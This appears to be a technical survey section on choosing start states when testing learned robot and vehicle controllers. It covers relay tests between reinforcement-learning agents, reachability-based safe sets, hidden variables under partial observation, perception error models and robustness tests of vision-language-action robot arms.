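1. For each of four simulated robots, train ten agents with each of four reinforcement-learning algorithms, which makes 160 agents.
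2. Let every agent make 200 runs of up to 1,000 steps and keep the 100 with the highest total reward.
3. Pick five states from each of these runs, early enough that at least 500 steps followed.
4. Start every other agent for that robot from these states and record whether it lasts 500 steps without a fall.

Each agent therefore supplies 500 starts and faces 19,500 from the other 39 agents for its robot. The following table compares agents from two of the algorithms, PPO and SAC. The baseline columns give the agents' ordinary failure rates, and the relay columns give their failure rates from the states of other agents that had trained with the same algorithm:

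| Robot | SAC, baseline | SAC, relay | PPO, baseline | PPO, relay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 0.9% | 38.0% | 3.9% | 81.6% |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 0.8% | 26.9% | 0.0% | 70.1% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 0.4% | 32.6% | 0.9% | 56.5% |
| Ant (four legs) | 0.6% | 2.7% | 1.0% | 3.5% |

Lan and colleagues describe the baseline both as the result of regular testing and as the agents' failure rate from their own recorded states. The Ant's failure rate stayed at 10% or below for every pair of algorithms, probably because a four-legged robot is hard to tip over.

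In this test, another agent with the same body and motors has already kept going for at least 500 steps from each start. We therefore know, without computing the viability kernel, that the agent that takes over could avoid falling for at least that long. The evidence is slightly weaker than a proof, since the PPO humanoids had a baseline failure rate of 3.9% from their own states.

The falls came mainly from differences in posture. Lan and colleagues saw that each humanoid agent kept its upper body in one particular position while it ran, and that this position varied between agents. An agent that took over from another first had to move the body into its own posture, and it often lost its balance doing so. Most falls came quickly. SAC humanoids failed from 21% of the other SAC agents' states within 50 steps, 31% within 100 and 38% within the full 500. A tester who stopped after 100 steps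 would miss about a fifth of the failures.

The simulator's strict definition of a fall explains only a little of this. Lan and colleagues also let the robots continue after the simulator would have ended the run, and counted a failure only if total reward was below 1,500, where about 2,800 is normal. This lowered SAC's failure rate from 38.0% to 32.5%.

Relay results also depend heavily on which controller ran first. SAC humanoids failed from 17% of the states reached by SAC agents with randomly chosen training settings, 49% of those reached by PPO agents, and 84% of those reached by agents from SA-PPO, a version of PPO that trains controllers to withstand altered observations. Lan and colleagues suggest that the agents with random settings were easier to take over from because they ran more slowly. A tester should therefore report a separate rate for each source. These rates don't predict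 how often the robot will fall in service unless controllers take over from one another there, as when an automated car takes over from a human driver.

These starts cover only part of the viability kernel. They come from the better half of runs by agents that had all learned to move forward, so they are unlikely to include a robot recovering from a hard shove, although some controller could recover from many such states. When Lan and colleagues plotted the states of six humanoid agents in two dimensions, the agents' states hardly overlapped, even for agents trained with the same algorithm. This kind of plot can exaggerate gaps, but a training experiment also suggests that different agents reach different states. Adding starts from eight other SAC agents to a humanoid's training cut its relay failure rate from 38.0% to 11.4%, and adding starts from 16 did no better, at 13.2%. Lan and colleagues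 think that even 16 agents don't cover all the ways a humanoid can run.

They got better results by restarting training from states in the agent's own earlier runs, favoring those with low estimated future reward. This cut the rate to 5.8%. A tester with access to the same reward estimates can use them to pick difficult starts. For SAC humanoids, the estimate averaged 103 for relay starts that ended in a fall and 305 for those that didn't. For the one-legged Hopper, the averages were 337 and 355, too close to be much use.

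### Separating harder starts from poor generalisation

A controller may do badly from unusual starts because it never learned to handle them, or because they are difficult for any controller. Reda and colleagues ran an experiment that helps to distinguish these causes. They varied the width κ of the range from which the simulator drew each joint's starting angle, from the usual narrow range (κ = 0) to everything the joint allows (κ = 1). At several widths, they compared controllers trained on the narrow range with controllers trained at the width being tested.

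This table gives the average total reward over ten repetitions. The last two columns split the loss relative to an ordinary test with narrow starts:

| Robot and width | Ordinary test | Matched training | Narrow training | Loss despite matched training | Further loss from narrow training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2D, κ = 0.3 | 2,459 | 2,359 | 644 | 100 | 1,715 |
| Walker2D, κ = 0.5 | 2,459 | 1,793 | 199 | 667 | 1,593 |
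| Walker2D, κ = 1 | 2,459 | 585 | 9.8 | 1,874 | 575 |
| Ant, κ = 1 | 3,422 | 3,139 | 1,647 | 283 | 1,492 |
| HalfCheetah, κ = 1 | 2,808 | 2,002 | 2,118 | 807 | None |

The result at κ = 0.3 is stronger evidence of poor generalisation than the drop from 2,459 to 9.8, because most of that drop remains after matched training. A controller can learn to handle the κ = 0.3 starts almost as well as normal ones, but with narrow training it lost nearly three quarters of its reward. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, narrow training did not reduce the reward, and its small advantage over matched training may be due to chance.

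The matched column isn't a perfect measure of difficulty. Broad starts slow down learning, so those controllers might have improved with more training, which would have removed some of the loss at κ = 1. Some full-width starts may also lead to failure under any controller. Still, training a second controller on the test's own starts is useful when a tester can do it, because if that controller succeeds where the original fails, the failures were avoidable.

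### Shifted starts in recent tests

The controllers in these two studies date from 2020 and 2023 and learned from a narrow range of start states on standard benchmarks. Builders of humanoid robots now often vary the starting posture on purpose, so the old failure rates are weak evidence of how often current machines fail. A robot can still fall because its training left out some start states.

*Beyond Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that had learned to walk with its arms fixed. When the robot held one arm out sideways, its measured tilt rose from 0.24 to 0.97 within two seconds and it fell. The arm's weight put a steady sideways load on a hip joint that walking already loads heavily. The arms had stayed in the same position in every training run, so varying the legs more widely wouldn't have revealed the problem. The solution was to move the arms during training, through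 rest poses, scripted sequences and random poses, and to let the controller observe the arms' positions and speeds.

Shifted starts also cause failures in much smaller systems. *Accelerated Online Reinforcement Learning using Auxiliary Start State Distributions* (Mehra, Capone and Schneider, 2025) uses a maze with four state variables, in which a narrow bridge runs between two pits of lava. A policy trained only on recorded expert runs did well from the usual starts and much worse from starts elsewhere in the maze. An ordinary test covers only the states the policy reaches from its usual starts, so it would have missed this drop in performance.

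Mehra and colleagues' own method also takes its training starts from expert runs, but picks a state more often if recent runs from it ended early. With a limit of 500 steps, a state whose last run ended after 100 steps gets a weight of 0.8, and one whose last run lasted 450 steps gets 0.1. The resulting policies performed better from shifted starts. When they set the weights at the beginning of training and left them unchanged, this advantage faded later in training, because the states that were dangerous for an untrained policy were no longer the ones the policy needed to practise.

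Tests of fallen humanoids now use many poses. In *Embedding Classical Balance Control Principles in Reinforcement Learning for Humanoid Recovery* (2026), a simulated robot stood up in 93.4% of 10,000 trials, starting from positions that included squatting, kneeling, sitting and lying. It mostly failed when it got stuck in a position and couldn't rise before the time limit. The statistical error is about half a percentage point, but a different mix of poses could change the average much more. *Learning Getting-Up Policies for Real-World Humanoid Robots* (2025) reports that a real robot got up in 78.3% of attempts and rolled over in 98.3%, on surfaces that included snow, grass and stone tiles. The version trained with varied postures got up more reliably than the one trained without them. The simulated and real results come from different robots and controllers, so the gap between them doesn't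 measure how much simulation overstates performance.

The number of starts matters as well as the number of trials. *Test-Time Motion Steering for Perceptive Humanoid Fall Recovery* (2026) tested each method from 46 starting configurations, with 20 trials from each, or 920 in all. Repeating a start is informative if the outcome varies, and the researchers wanted to see whether their robot could stand up in several different ways. But one of the rival methods followed the same route every time. For a controller like that, 920 trials provide little more information than 46. If it never failed, and the 46 starts were random draws, the test would support a failure rate below 6.3%, not the 0.33% that 920 independent trials would support.

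Changing only the start also makes it easier to tell what caused a failure. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes changes in the start distribution from changes in how the system moves, what it observes and how the reward works. In its test of start states, the agent begins on the right side of a grid instead of the bottom, while the target and the obstacles stay where they were. If a tester also moved the obstacles, either change could have caused a failure.

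### Learning which starts are recoverable

Relay starts need another controller that happens to have visited the right states. The Hamilton–Jacobi value function covers every state, and a neural network can approximate it when a grid would be too large. DeepReach, a widely used method, represents the value as

$$V_\theta(s,t)=l(s)+(T-t)\,\Pi_\theta(s,t)$$

where l(s) is the signed distance to the failure set, T is the end of the period and Π_θ is the network. At t = T the second term vanishes, so the value there is correct by construction. As *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) explains, the training program draws states uniformly, measures how badly V_θ violates the Hamilton–Jacobi equation at each of them and adjusts the network to reduce the error. It begins near T and works backwards in time.

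The network doesn't need to store a value for every state, but it can still put the boundary in the wrong place. DeepReach needs more data to locate the boundary as the system gets more complex. *Bridging Model Predictive Control and Deep Learning for Scalable Reachability Analysis* (2025) adds guidance from a planning program, which simulates many action sequences from a state and uses the results to estimate the correct value. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng and Sahin, 2026) reports accurate value functions on benchmark problems with up to 80 dimensions. It also tests the method on a model racing car with more than 16,000 sensor inputs, although the car's physical state has far fewer variables.

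*Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) stresses that such networks have no guarantee, because their approximation errors are unknown. Sampled runs can provide one. The network defines a safety policy that picks actions to keep the estimated value high. The tester draws start states with an estimated value of at least δ, runs the safety policy from each and counts the failures. If there are too many, the tester raises δ and repeats the test with new start states. If no run fails, the usual binomial bound applies to the set of states with an estimated value of at least δ.

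Raising δ makes the set safer but smaller, so testers need to measure both effects. *From Global to Local* (Smith, Deglurkar and colleagues, 2026) first computes a deliberately cautious safe set with the scenario approach, then uses extra computation during operation to recover some of the states it excluded. *Reliable Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability via Subsolution Learning on Exact Local Windows* (2026) compares its method with DeepReach on a quadrotor with ten state variables that flies among spheres. No grid solution exists for comparison, so the paper runs each method's safety policy from states that the method had marked as safe. With DeepReach, between 0.10% and 13.2% of runs ended in a collision, depending on the setting, compared with 0.004% to 0.16% with the new method.

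A method can easily get a low collision rate by marking very few states as safe, so the researchers also measured how much of a reference safe set each method found. Their method found 99.5% of that set with few obstacles but only 79% with many, because it left out areas around spheres that had merged. These areas are difficult to fly in, and a tester who chose start states only from those marked safe would hardly test them.

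All these runs use the safety policy, not the controller under test. The tester uses the results to classify each state as viable or undecided, and can then start the controller under test from the viable states.

### Compressing the state into a map

A tester can also try to map where one particular controller succeeds. Although a humanoid has dozens of variables, a controller that works tends to coordinate them, so its runs may stay close to a surface with only a few dimensions. Vieira, Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues, in *MORALS*, use this to estimate a region of attraction from recorded runs:

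1. Train one neural network to compress each state into two numbers and another to reconstruct the state from them.
2. Train a third network to predict how the two numbers change over time.
3. Divide the resulting square into cells and work out which cells can lead to which others, with a margin for error.
4. Mark each cell according to whether it leads only to success, only to failure or possibly to either.

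To classify a new start, the program compresses it and looks up its cell. Vieira and colleagues trained the networks on 1,000 runs for a humanoid with 67 variables learning to stand up. Of the starts the map marked as successful, 91% succeeded (precision), and the map found 91% of all successful starts (recall).

These figures are less impressive than they look, because the controller succeeded from most starts. Vieira and colleagues also tried compressing the state to three numbers. That map marked every valid state as successful and had a precision of 89%, which implies that about 89% of the test starts succeeded. Out of 1,000 such starts, about 890 would succeed and 110 would fail. With precision and recall both at 91%, the two-number map would mark about 810 of the successes and 80 of the failures as safe, so it would miss most of the failing starts that a safety tester is looking for.

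In a harder version of the task, the controller succeeded from only 50 to 65% of starts. The map's precision fell to 78% and its recall rose to 96%. If 60% of starts succeed, the map wrongly marks about 160 of every 400 failures as safe. That is still too many, but the map separates failures from successes better than before, even though its precision is lower. In the original task, doubling the margin for error raised precision by only one point, to 92%, and cut recall to 56%.

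Compression can also remove the variable that decides the outcome. The town shuttle at 15 m/s with a gap of 20 m stops if the friction coefficient is 0.6 and crashes if it is 0.4, but a map that keeps only speed and gap puts both starts at the same point. The reconstruction network might well drop friction, because an error of 0.2 in friction adds only 0.04 to the squared error, while an error of 20 m in the gap adds 400. Rescaling the variables reduces this imbalance, and the network that predicts movement gives some protection because it needs friction to predict how fast the shuttle will slow. Neither ensures that the map keeps a rare but dangerous difference.

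Vieira and colleagues acknowledge that their estimate is not conservative and that the recorded runs must include enough starts near the boundary between success and failure. The map also assigns a cell to every state, including states unlike anything in the recordings. A tester should therefore draw new starts from the cells marked as safe and run the actual controller from them. Ideally, some of these starts should share a cell but differ as much as possible in the full state, such as the same crouch with the arms in different positions. If some starts in a cell end in a fall and others don't, the map has dropped information that affects the outcome, and the tester can't treat that cell as safe.

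## Choosing starts when the controller sees only part of the state

A tester can write down a complete start state, but the controller usually observes only part of it. Suppose a car at 20 m/s is 35 m from a stationary obstacle. On a dry road, full braking slows it at 8 m/s² and it stops in 25 m. On a wet road that allows only 4 m/s², it needs 50 m and hits the obstacle at 11 m/s. If the camera image looks the same on both roads, the controller gets the same observation from both start states, although the car can stop in time only on the dry road.

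Friction is then part of the hidden state. Suppose a tester runs this start 100 times with full braking, 50 times on each road, and logs only images and speeds. The log shows 50 collisions that look random, although friction determined every one. A colleague who uses the wet road one time in ten will report 10 collisions in 100 runs. The two results can be reconciled only if both testers set the friction and record it with the observation. A simple design is to run each start in pairs, with the same observation but different values of the hidden variable.

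### What the controller can infer

A belief is a probability distribution over the states the system might be in, given everything the controller has observed and done so far. If 10% of roads are wet, the initial belief that this road is wet is 10%. Suppose the camera then detects a shine that appears on 80% of wet roads and 10% of dry ones. By Bayes' rule, the belief in a wet road rises to 0.08/(0.08 + 0.09), or 47%.

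If safety has to hold without exception, only the set of states that are still possible matters, not their probabilities. *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems* (2023) uses this set, which contains every state consistent with the controller's memory, as a worst-case counterpart to a belief. The controller can shrink the set by acting. If the car brakes fully for 0.2 s well before the obstacle, it slows by 1.6 m/s on the dry road and 0.8 m/s on the wet one, so a controller that remembers how much the car slowed can rule out one of the two roads.

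### When no single rule is safe

The viability kernel is defined for a controller that can choose a different action in every state. Under imperfect information, the controller must choose actions from its observations, using one rule that works for every state consistent with them. Suppose the car, still at 20 m/s with a gap of 35 m, can also swerve into the next lane, which works on either road if that lane is empty. The car cannot sense the friction or the traffic beside it.

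| Road | Next lane | Full braking | Swerving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | Empty | Safe | Safe |
| Dry | Occupied | Safe | Collides |
| Wet | Empty | Collides | Safe |
| Wet | Occupied | Collides | Collides |

The first three states are in the kernel because a controller that saw the full state could pick a safe action in each. A controller that sees the same image in all four states is safe in only two of them. Which two depends on whether it brakes or swerves, so no single largest safe set can replace the kernel.

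*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) gives an abstract example with six states, in which state 6 is the failure and state 5 leads to it. With full information, the kernel is {1, 2, 3, 4}. States 3 and 4 need different actions, but the sensor can give the same reading in both, so the best safe set that any controller can achieve from observations is {1, 2, 3} or {1, 2, 4}. States 1 and 2 stay in both sets because 1 always leads to 3 and 2 always leads to 4, so a controller that remembers where it started knows which action it needs. Without memory, the best safe sets shrink to {1, 3} or {2, 4}.

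Researchers who study such problems with finitely many states call a belief winning if some policy starting from it is certain to avoid the failure set. *Safe POMDP Online Planning via Shielding* (2023) replaces the kernel with a winning region, which is a collection of winning sets of possible states. A POMDP models a decision problem in which the controller receives observations instead of the state. The difficulty is that a system with n states has 2ⁿ − 1 nonempty sets of states, so even a road grid with four speeds and four gaps has 65,535. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) notes this exponential growth, and *Enforcing Almost-Sure Reachability in POMDPs* (2020) searches for a large winning region instead of the largest.

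Better sensors reduce the conflict gradually. Wan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation*, study safety gates, programs that check each proposed action before the system carries it out. Take two states that need different safe decisions. Let δ be the total-variation distance between their observations, which is the largest difference in the probability that the two states give to any event. If α is the chance that the gate would admit an unsafe action and 1 − β is how often it must admit a useful one, then

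$$\alpha+\beta+\delta\ge 1$$

With δ = 0.2 and α = 1%, the gate can admit useful actions at most 21% of the time. If the states are indistinguishable, the limit is 1%, however many observations the gate collects. If a gate is both reliable and useful on such a pair, the tester should suspect that the simulator unintentionally reveals the hidden variable, for example through a slightly darker road texture.

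A network can also discard information that its sensors provided. Some safety filters work on a latent, the short list of numbers into which a learned model compresses its observations. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) identifies the central assumption of these filters, which is that the latent contains the safety-critical features. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) divided such latents into cells. Almost every safe transition shared a cell with a hazard in a latent trained without safety labels, compared with fewer than half in a latent trained only on the labels. When filters on the two latents missed hazards at the same rate, the filter on the label-trained latent blocked about half as many safe actions.

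### Which benchmark makes a failure avoidable

The usual definition of an avoidable failure compares the controller with one that sees the full state. A tester can instead compare it with the best controller that has the same sensors. For example, if the road is dry in 90% of runs and the next lane is independently occupied in half of them, braking fails in 10% of runs, swerving fails in 50%, and a controller with full information fails in 5%.

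| Controller under test | All collisions | Avoidable with full information | Avoidable with the same sensors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always swerves | 50% | 45% | 40% |
| Always brakes | 10% | 5% | 0% |

Retraining can help the car that always swerves but not the one that always brakes, even though half of the braking car's collisions count as avoidable under the usual definition. To prevent those collisions, the designers would have to add a sensor for friction or for the next lane, or make the car approach more slowly.

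The last column compares averages and doesn't identify a set of starts. A car that brakes instead of swerving avoids collisions on dry roads with traffic alongside but has new ones on wet roads with an empty lane. Yang and Ozay search for failures of this kind, accepting only starts in the full-information kernel so that disturbances alone can't force the failure and the sensor's imperfections must contribute. Another controller may survive such a start and fail from one where the first controller was safe. A tester should report both benchmarks, since the gap between them shows how much the sensors' imperfections reduce safety.

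### The controller's own start state

Many controllers carry information from one step to the next. A recurrent neural network has a memory, a list of numbers that it updates with every observation, and a conventional system may have a state estimator that tracks speeds and distances. The outcome of a run then depends on this internal state as well as the physical state, so the tester has to choose a starting value for both.

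Suppose the car's controller needs 0.5 s of images to measure a distance, and keeps an estimate of whether the road is wet. It brakes fully once the gap falls to the stopping distance plus 5 m, which at 20 m/s is 30 m on a dry road and 55 m on a wet one. With no information about the road, it assumes that the road is wet. Here are two starts with three choices of memory:

| Memory at the start | Dry road, 30 m gap | Wet road, 70 m gap |
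|---|---|---|
| Reset | Collides at 9 m/s | Stops |
| Warmed up on the same road | Stops | Stops |
| Set to the wrong road | Stops | Collides at 13 m/s |

Resetting the controller's memory exposes failures in the first moments, such as after a reboot at speed or when a pedestrian appears from behind a van. In this example, the car travels 10 m before the controller can estimate the distance to the obstacle. This collision would not happen in service if the operator never switches the controller on in a moving car and the obstacle has been in view for some time. Resetting is still common because it is easy. *Generalization, Mayhems and Limits in Recurrent Proximal Policy Optimization* (2022) calls starting the memory at zero naive but leaves open how a controller should begin when it acts outside training.

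A warm-up feeds the controller observations for a while before the test begins. Researchers do the same in training, where they call it burn-in. In an experiment with synthetic data, *Tuning the burn-in phase in training recurrent neural networks improves their performance* (2026) found that without burn-in, the error from starting at zero influenced what the network learned and made its later outputs less accurate. A burn-in of at least 12 steps brought the outputs close to a benchmark network's. *Variational Recurrent Models for Solving Partially Observable Control Tasks* (2019) used up to 64 steps for simulated robots. No length suits every controller, so a tester can keep doubling the warm-up until the results stop changing.

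The physical system also has to reach the chosen start just as the warm-up ends. To start the car 35 m from the obstacle after 3 s of images, the tester can drive it at a steady 20 m/s from 95 m away, ignoring the controller's commands until the warm-up ends. But the controller would probably have braked earlier, in which case its memory contains an approach it would not have produced itself. The tester can instead take starts from the controller's own runs and save the memory along with the physical state. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) lists stored states and burn-in as remedies for inaccurate memory in training. Saved memory is safe to reuse only with the same version of the network, because retraining can change what the saved values represent.

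Neither method reliably produces a confident mistake. In the second start of the table, the car has just left a dry street for a wet one and still uses the dry estimate, so it brakes 25 m too late. To find such failures, the tester has to write a wrong value into the estimator or feed it observations that lead to one. The errors should be ones that could occur, such as those recorded when road conditions changed in earlier runs. The tester should also record how long the estimate takes to recover, since a mistake that lasts 0.1 s delays braking by only 2 m.

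Some controllers use a fixed window of recent observations instead of a memory. Havens and colleagues point out that methods based on Lyapunov functions may not apply to these controllers, because the action doesn't depend on the current state alone. A controller that uses the last five images needs four earlier images, recorded or invented, before it can take its first action. If the tester fills the window with five copies of the first image, a moving car appears to be standing still.

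### Three ways to model perception errors

The simplest model puts a fixed limit on the measurement error. If x is the true state, the controller receives x + e, where each component of e stays within a stated range. On a dry road, the car begins braking at a measured gap of 30 m and needs 25 m to stop, so it is safe as long as the camera never overestimates the gap by more than 5 m. This calculation doesn't require a model of the camera, but the limit has to cover the camera's worst error anywhere in the operating region.

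Errors usually depend on the state, so a model can use different error limits for different states. If the camera's error is up to 5% of the distance, a fixed limit for gaps up to 100 m has to be 5 m, although the error is at most 1.25 m at 25 m, where it determines whether the car stops. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2025) computes separate limits for different parts of the state space by applying conformal prediction to measured errors instead of clearances. For a simulated car that has to climb out of a valley, this gave much smaller sets of reachable states than limits that varied only with time. A later version, *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025), uses a genetic algorithm to choose the parts. Each part needs 99 measurements of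 its own for a limit at the 1% level, so 20 parts need 1,980.

The third model produces images. The tester chooses a state, a simulator or a neural network renders what the camera would see there, and the controller processes the result. Unlike an error limit, this can reveal which feature of a scene causes a failure. But the results are only as good as the images, and the tester has to choose the lighting and weather as well as the position.

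### Mapping the failures of a taxiing aircraft

A search for dangerous images among all possible pixel values would be hopeless, and most of what it found would not look like a runway. Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, searched over states instead. They simulated a small aircraft that taxis at 5 m/s and fails if it moves 10 m or more from the centreline. A neural network estimates its sideways position and heading from a camera on the right wing, and a simple formula steers. Their method has three steps:

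1. Render an image at each point of a grid with 101 values each of sideways position, distance along the runway and heading, about a million points in all, and record how the controller steers there.
2. Treat the result as an ordinary table from states to actions, and use Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to find every start from which the aircraft leaves the runway.
3. Examine the images at those starts to find out what went wrong.

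They also computed the failing starts for an ideal network that always estimates the state correctly. The steering formula stays the same, so any extra failures with the real network come from its vision. These extra failures were more common to the right of the centreline, where the wing camera captures less of the runway. In the morning, 110 m along, the network mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline and the aircraft steered off. When the researchers covered the marking in the image, the aircraft stayed on. At 9 p.m. the marking was too dark to cause this error, and the same start was safe. But near the left edge at 190 m, the network couldn't detect the centreline at 9 p.m., and a start that was safe in the morning failed. A tester who recorded position and heading without the time of day would get contradictory results.

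The whole analysis took 6.5 hours. Chakraborty and Bansal estimate that simulating a run from every grid point, at 6 s each, would have taken 67.5 days. A tester who wants a single example of the runway-marking failure, rather than a complete map, would find it faster with random runs, which hit it once in 145 attempts on average, or about 15 minutes. The map is approximate because it doesn't cover images between grid points, and each time of day needs a new one. For an indoor robot with five state variables instead of three, the same method took 6.5 days, six of them for rendering images and running the network. In one of the failures it found, the robot drove into a glass door.

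Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, returned to the taxiing aircraft, using error limits instead of one image per state. They measured the network's errors on test images and asked whether the aircraft would stay on the runway for 20 s if an adversary chose the worst errors within the limits throughout. An aircraft starting on the centreline stayed on the runway with limits that covered up to 99.68% of the measured errors. That figure is a share of errors, not a probability that a run is safe. If the controller used one image a second and the errors were independent, about 6% of 20-second runs would include an error beyond the limits, although one such error would not necessarily push the aircraft off the runway. With slightly wider limits, covering 99.7%, the start was no longer safe, but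 changing the settings of the steering formula made it safe again without changing the network.

In their second case, Lin, Pinto and Bansal simulated a rover driving in the dark among obstacles. The rover's possible position error grew by 0.1 m every second until it switched on its headlights. They ran 10,000 simulations with random errors from each grid state and kept the worst result, but this missed many of the unsafe starts that the reachability calculation found. The random estimates had settled after a tenth of the runs, so a tester watching them would have had no reason to continue. Random errors tend to cancel out over a run, while a camera error that is always in the same direction steers the rover steadily towards an obstacle.

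These calculations apply to one fixed controller. Lin, Pinto and Bansal leave to future work the harder question of whether any controller could stay safe with such errors. A tester would need to answer it before calling the failures avoidable with the same sensors.

### Proofs over rendered images

Newer work tries to cover every image the camera could produce from a state. A renderer g(s, z) generates an image from the state s and a few extra numbers z that describe the variation between images, and a verifier bounds the controller's actions over whole ranges of both. The taxiing controller is still a standard problem in this field. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) includes a version with two state variables and two numbers in z. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* (2025) combines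 an image generator with reachability in a similar way to train controllers for landing a simulated plane and for keeping a simulated and a physical vehicle in lane.

*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) applies the idea to a car that has to brake for a stationary obstacle. One network estimates the distance from a small camera image, and a second, trained by reinforcement learning, sets the brakes 20 times a second. The start states, which cover distances up to 60 m and speeds up to 30 m/s, are divided into 10,000 cells. For each cell, the program first simulates sampled runs and marks the whole cell as failed if any run fails. If none fails, it tries to prove that every start in the cell is safe for every image the renderer can produce.

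| Renderer and verifier | Proved safe | Failure found | Unresolved | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier grayscale renderer, earlier verifier | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 | 374 |
| Earlier grayscale renderer, new verifier | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 | 1,043 |
| New colour renderer, new verifier | 4,677 | 3,498 | 1,825 | 550 |

The program had not yet analysed 1,822 of the unresolved colour cells. In the grayscale case, nearly all the cells that the earlier verifier had left unresolved were safe.

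The published constants also show how many of the failures were unavoidable. Full braking in this benchmark slows the car at 7.93 m/s², so no controller can stop it in time from speed v if the gap is less than v²/15.86. These starts fill 31.5% of the range, and the cells with a failure must contain all of them. In the grayscale case those cells make up 34.6% of the range, so avoidable failures can occupy at most about 3%.

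The earlier renderer varied its images with random numbers that had no physical meaning. In the new renderer, z stands for physical quantities such as lighting, so a proof covers a known range of conditions. But the verifier lets z change independently at every step, 20 times a second. This makes its proofs stronger than necessary, and a failure could depend on lighting that flickers in a way it never would on a real street. A tester should repeat such a failure with z held constant.

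The proofs hold for rendered images, not for a real camera. Akinwande and colleagues trained and checked their renderer on simulated images, and they have no formal bound on how far its output differs from what a camera would see. For the colour case, they also replaced the benchmark's network for estimating distance with one that is easier to verify. In 10 GPU-hours, the program proved 120 cells safe with the replacement and 10 with a network of the original kind and size. But the replacement's average error was 0.38 m, against 0.17 m for the original kind, so choosing a network because it is easy to verify may make distance estimates less accurate.

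### Hidden variables that nobody can set

All these methods need a list of hidden variables and a way to set them. In a simulator, the tester can set anything the program models. On a test track, the tester can wet the road but can't choose how the wind gusts, and in recorded traffic nobody can change what another driver intended to do. When the tester can't set a variable, the test gives an average failure rate over whatever values occurred. If the tester can measure the variable afterwards, they can still compute a separate failure rate for each value, but not for combinations that never occurred.

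A controller's memory can be just as inaccessible. If the manufacturer supplies the controller as a sealed unit, the tester can influence its memory only through the observations it receives. Wrong estimates that take an hour of unusual driving to build up will probably never appear in 30-second test runs.

Repeated runs sometimes reveal an unknown variable. When a car stops in half of its runs from one recorded start and crashes in the other half, something that nobody recorded probably differs between them. Repeats reveal nothing if the variable stays the same throughout the test. Suppose 1% of cars leave the factory with tyres that grip poorly in the wet, and the tester has five cars. There is a 95% chance that none of the five has the bad tyres. Ten thousand runs wouldn't change that, because they would all use the same five cars. The tester would need 299 cars to rule out, with 95% confidence,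 a fault in more than 1% of cars.

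## Setting starts for robot arms controlled from camera images

Testers can't control some parts of a robot arm's start state, but they can easily set the arm's first pose and the positions of the objects on the table. Ordinary tests hardly vary either. Many recent arms use a vision-language-action model (VLA) as a controller. A VLA is a large neural network that receives camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", often along with the arm's joint angles, and outputs arm movements. Engineers usually take a network already trained on images and text and train it further to imitate recorded robot runs. OpenVLA, an open-source example with 7 billion parameters, learned from more than 970,000 such runs.

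Researchers often compare vision-language-action models (VLAs) on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tabletop tasks in four groups called Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. The standard test uses 50 start states for each task, for a total of 2,000 runs, as *MachEmbodied-U0* (2026) describes. The arm starts each run in nearly the same pose, the objects' starting positions vary only a little, and the models have usually trained on demonstrations of the same tasks. Scores above 95% are now common.

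### Moving only the arm

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten VLAs under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera viewpoint, the arm's initial pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. Changing only the arm's initial pose cut the success rate from 94.2% to 6.6% for π0, from 97.1% to 37.2% for OpenVLA-OFT and from 95.2% to 50.3% for UniVLA.

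One possible reason is that the models had memorised movements that work only from the usual pose. In a separate experiment, Fei and colleagues kept the scene the same but named a different object in the instruction, and the success rate fell almost to zero. In one run, a model told to pick up the butter picked up the alphabet soup, as it had in the original task. This experiment didn't change the arm's starting pose, but it shows that a familiar scene can trigger a familiar movement regardless of the instruction.

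They also tested pairs of changes on OpenVLA-OFT. Let s₀₀ be the success rate with no change, s₁₀ and s₀₁ the rates with one change each, and s₁₁ the rate with both. Their measure of interaction simplifies to

$$\Delta=\frac{s_{11}s_{00}-s_{10}s_{01}}{(s_{00}+s_{10}+s_{01}+s_{11})^2}$$

Δ is zero when each change removes the same share of successes with or without the other. For example, if success is 97% normally, 40% with a new arm pose and 60% with a new camera viewpoint, Δ is zero when success with both changes is about 25%. Fei and colleagues found consistently negative values, so a tester who changes one thing at a time will probably overestimate success when two things change together.

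### How far the arm moved

Fei and colleagues describe the changes as modest and give their size in joint positions as 0.1 to 0.5, without a unit. If these are radians, the usual unit in robot simulators, the range is about 6° to 29°. Turning a joint half a metre from the gripper by that much moves the gripper 5 to 25 cm, and 25 cm is a long way on a tabletop.

The description also leaves unclear whether the number applies to each joint or to all of them combined. On an arm with seven joints, a combined change of 0.5 could mean 11° at every joint instead of 29°. Repeating a test like this requires the actual joint angles for each start.

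The final starts are also not a random sample of pose changes. Fei and colleagues generated 2,000 candidates for each kind of change, removed those that all or most of the models they tried had solved, and balanced the rest. This left 1,550 arm starts and 10,030 tests in total. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under changed arm starts was 37.2% on the candidates and 31.9% on the final set. Removing easy starts makes differences between good models easier to see, but the resulting score doesn't estimate how often a robot would fail after a random change of pose.

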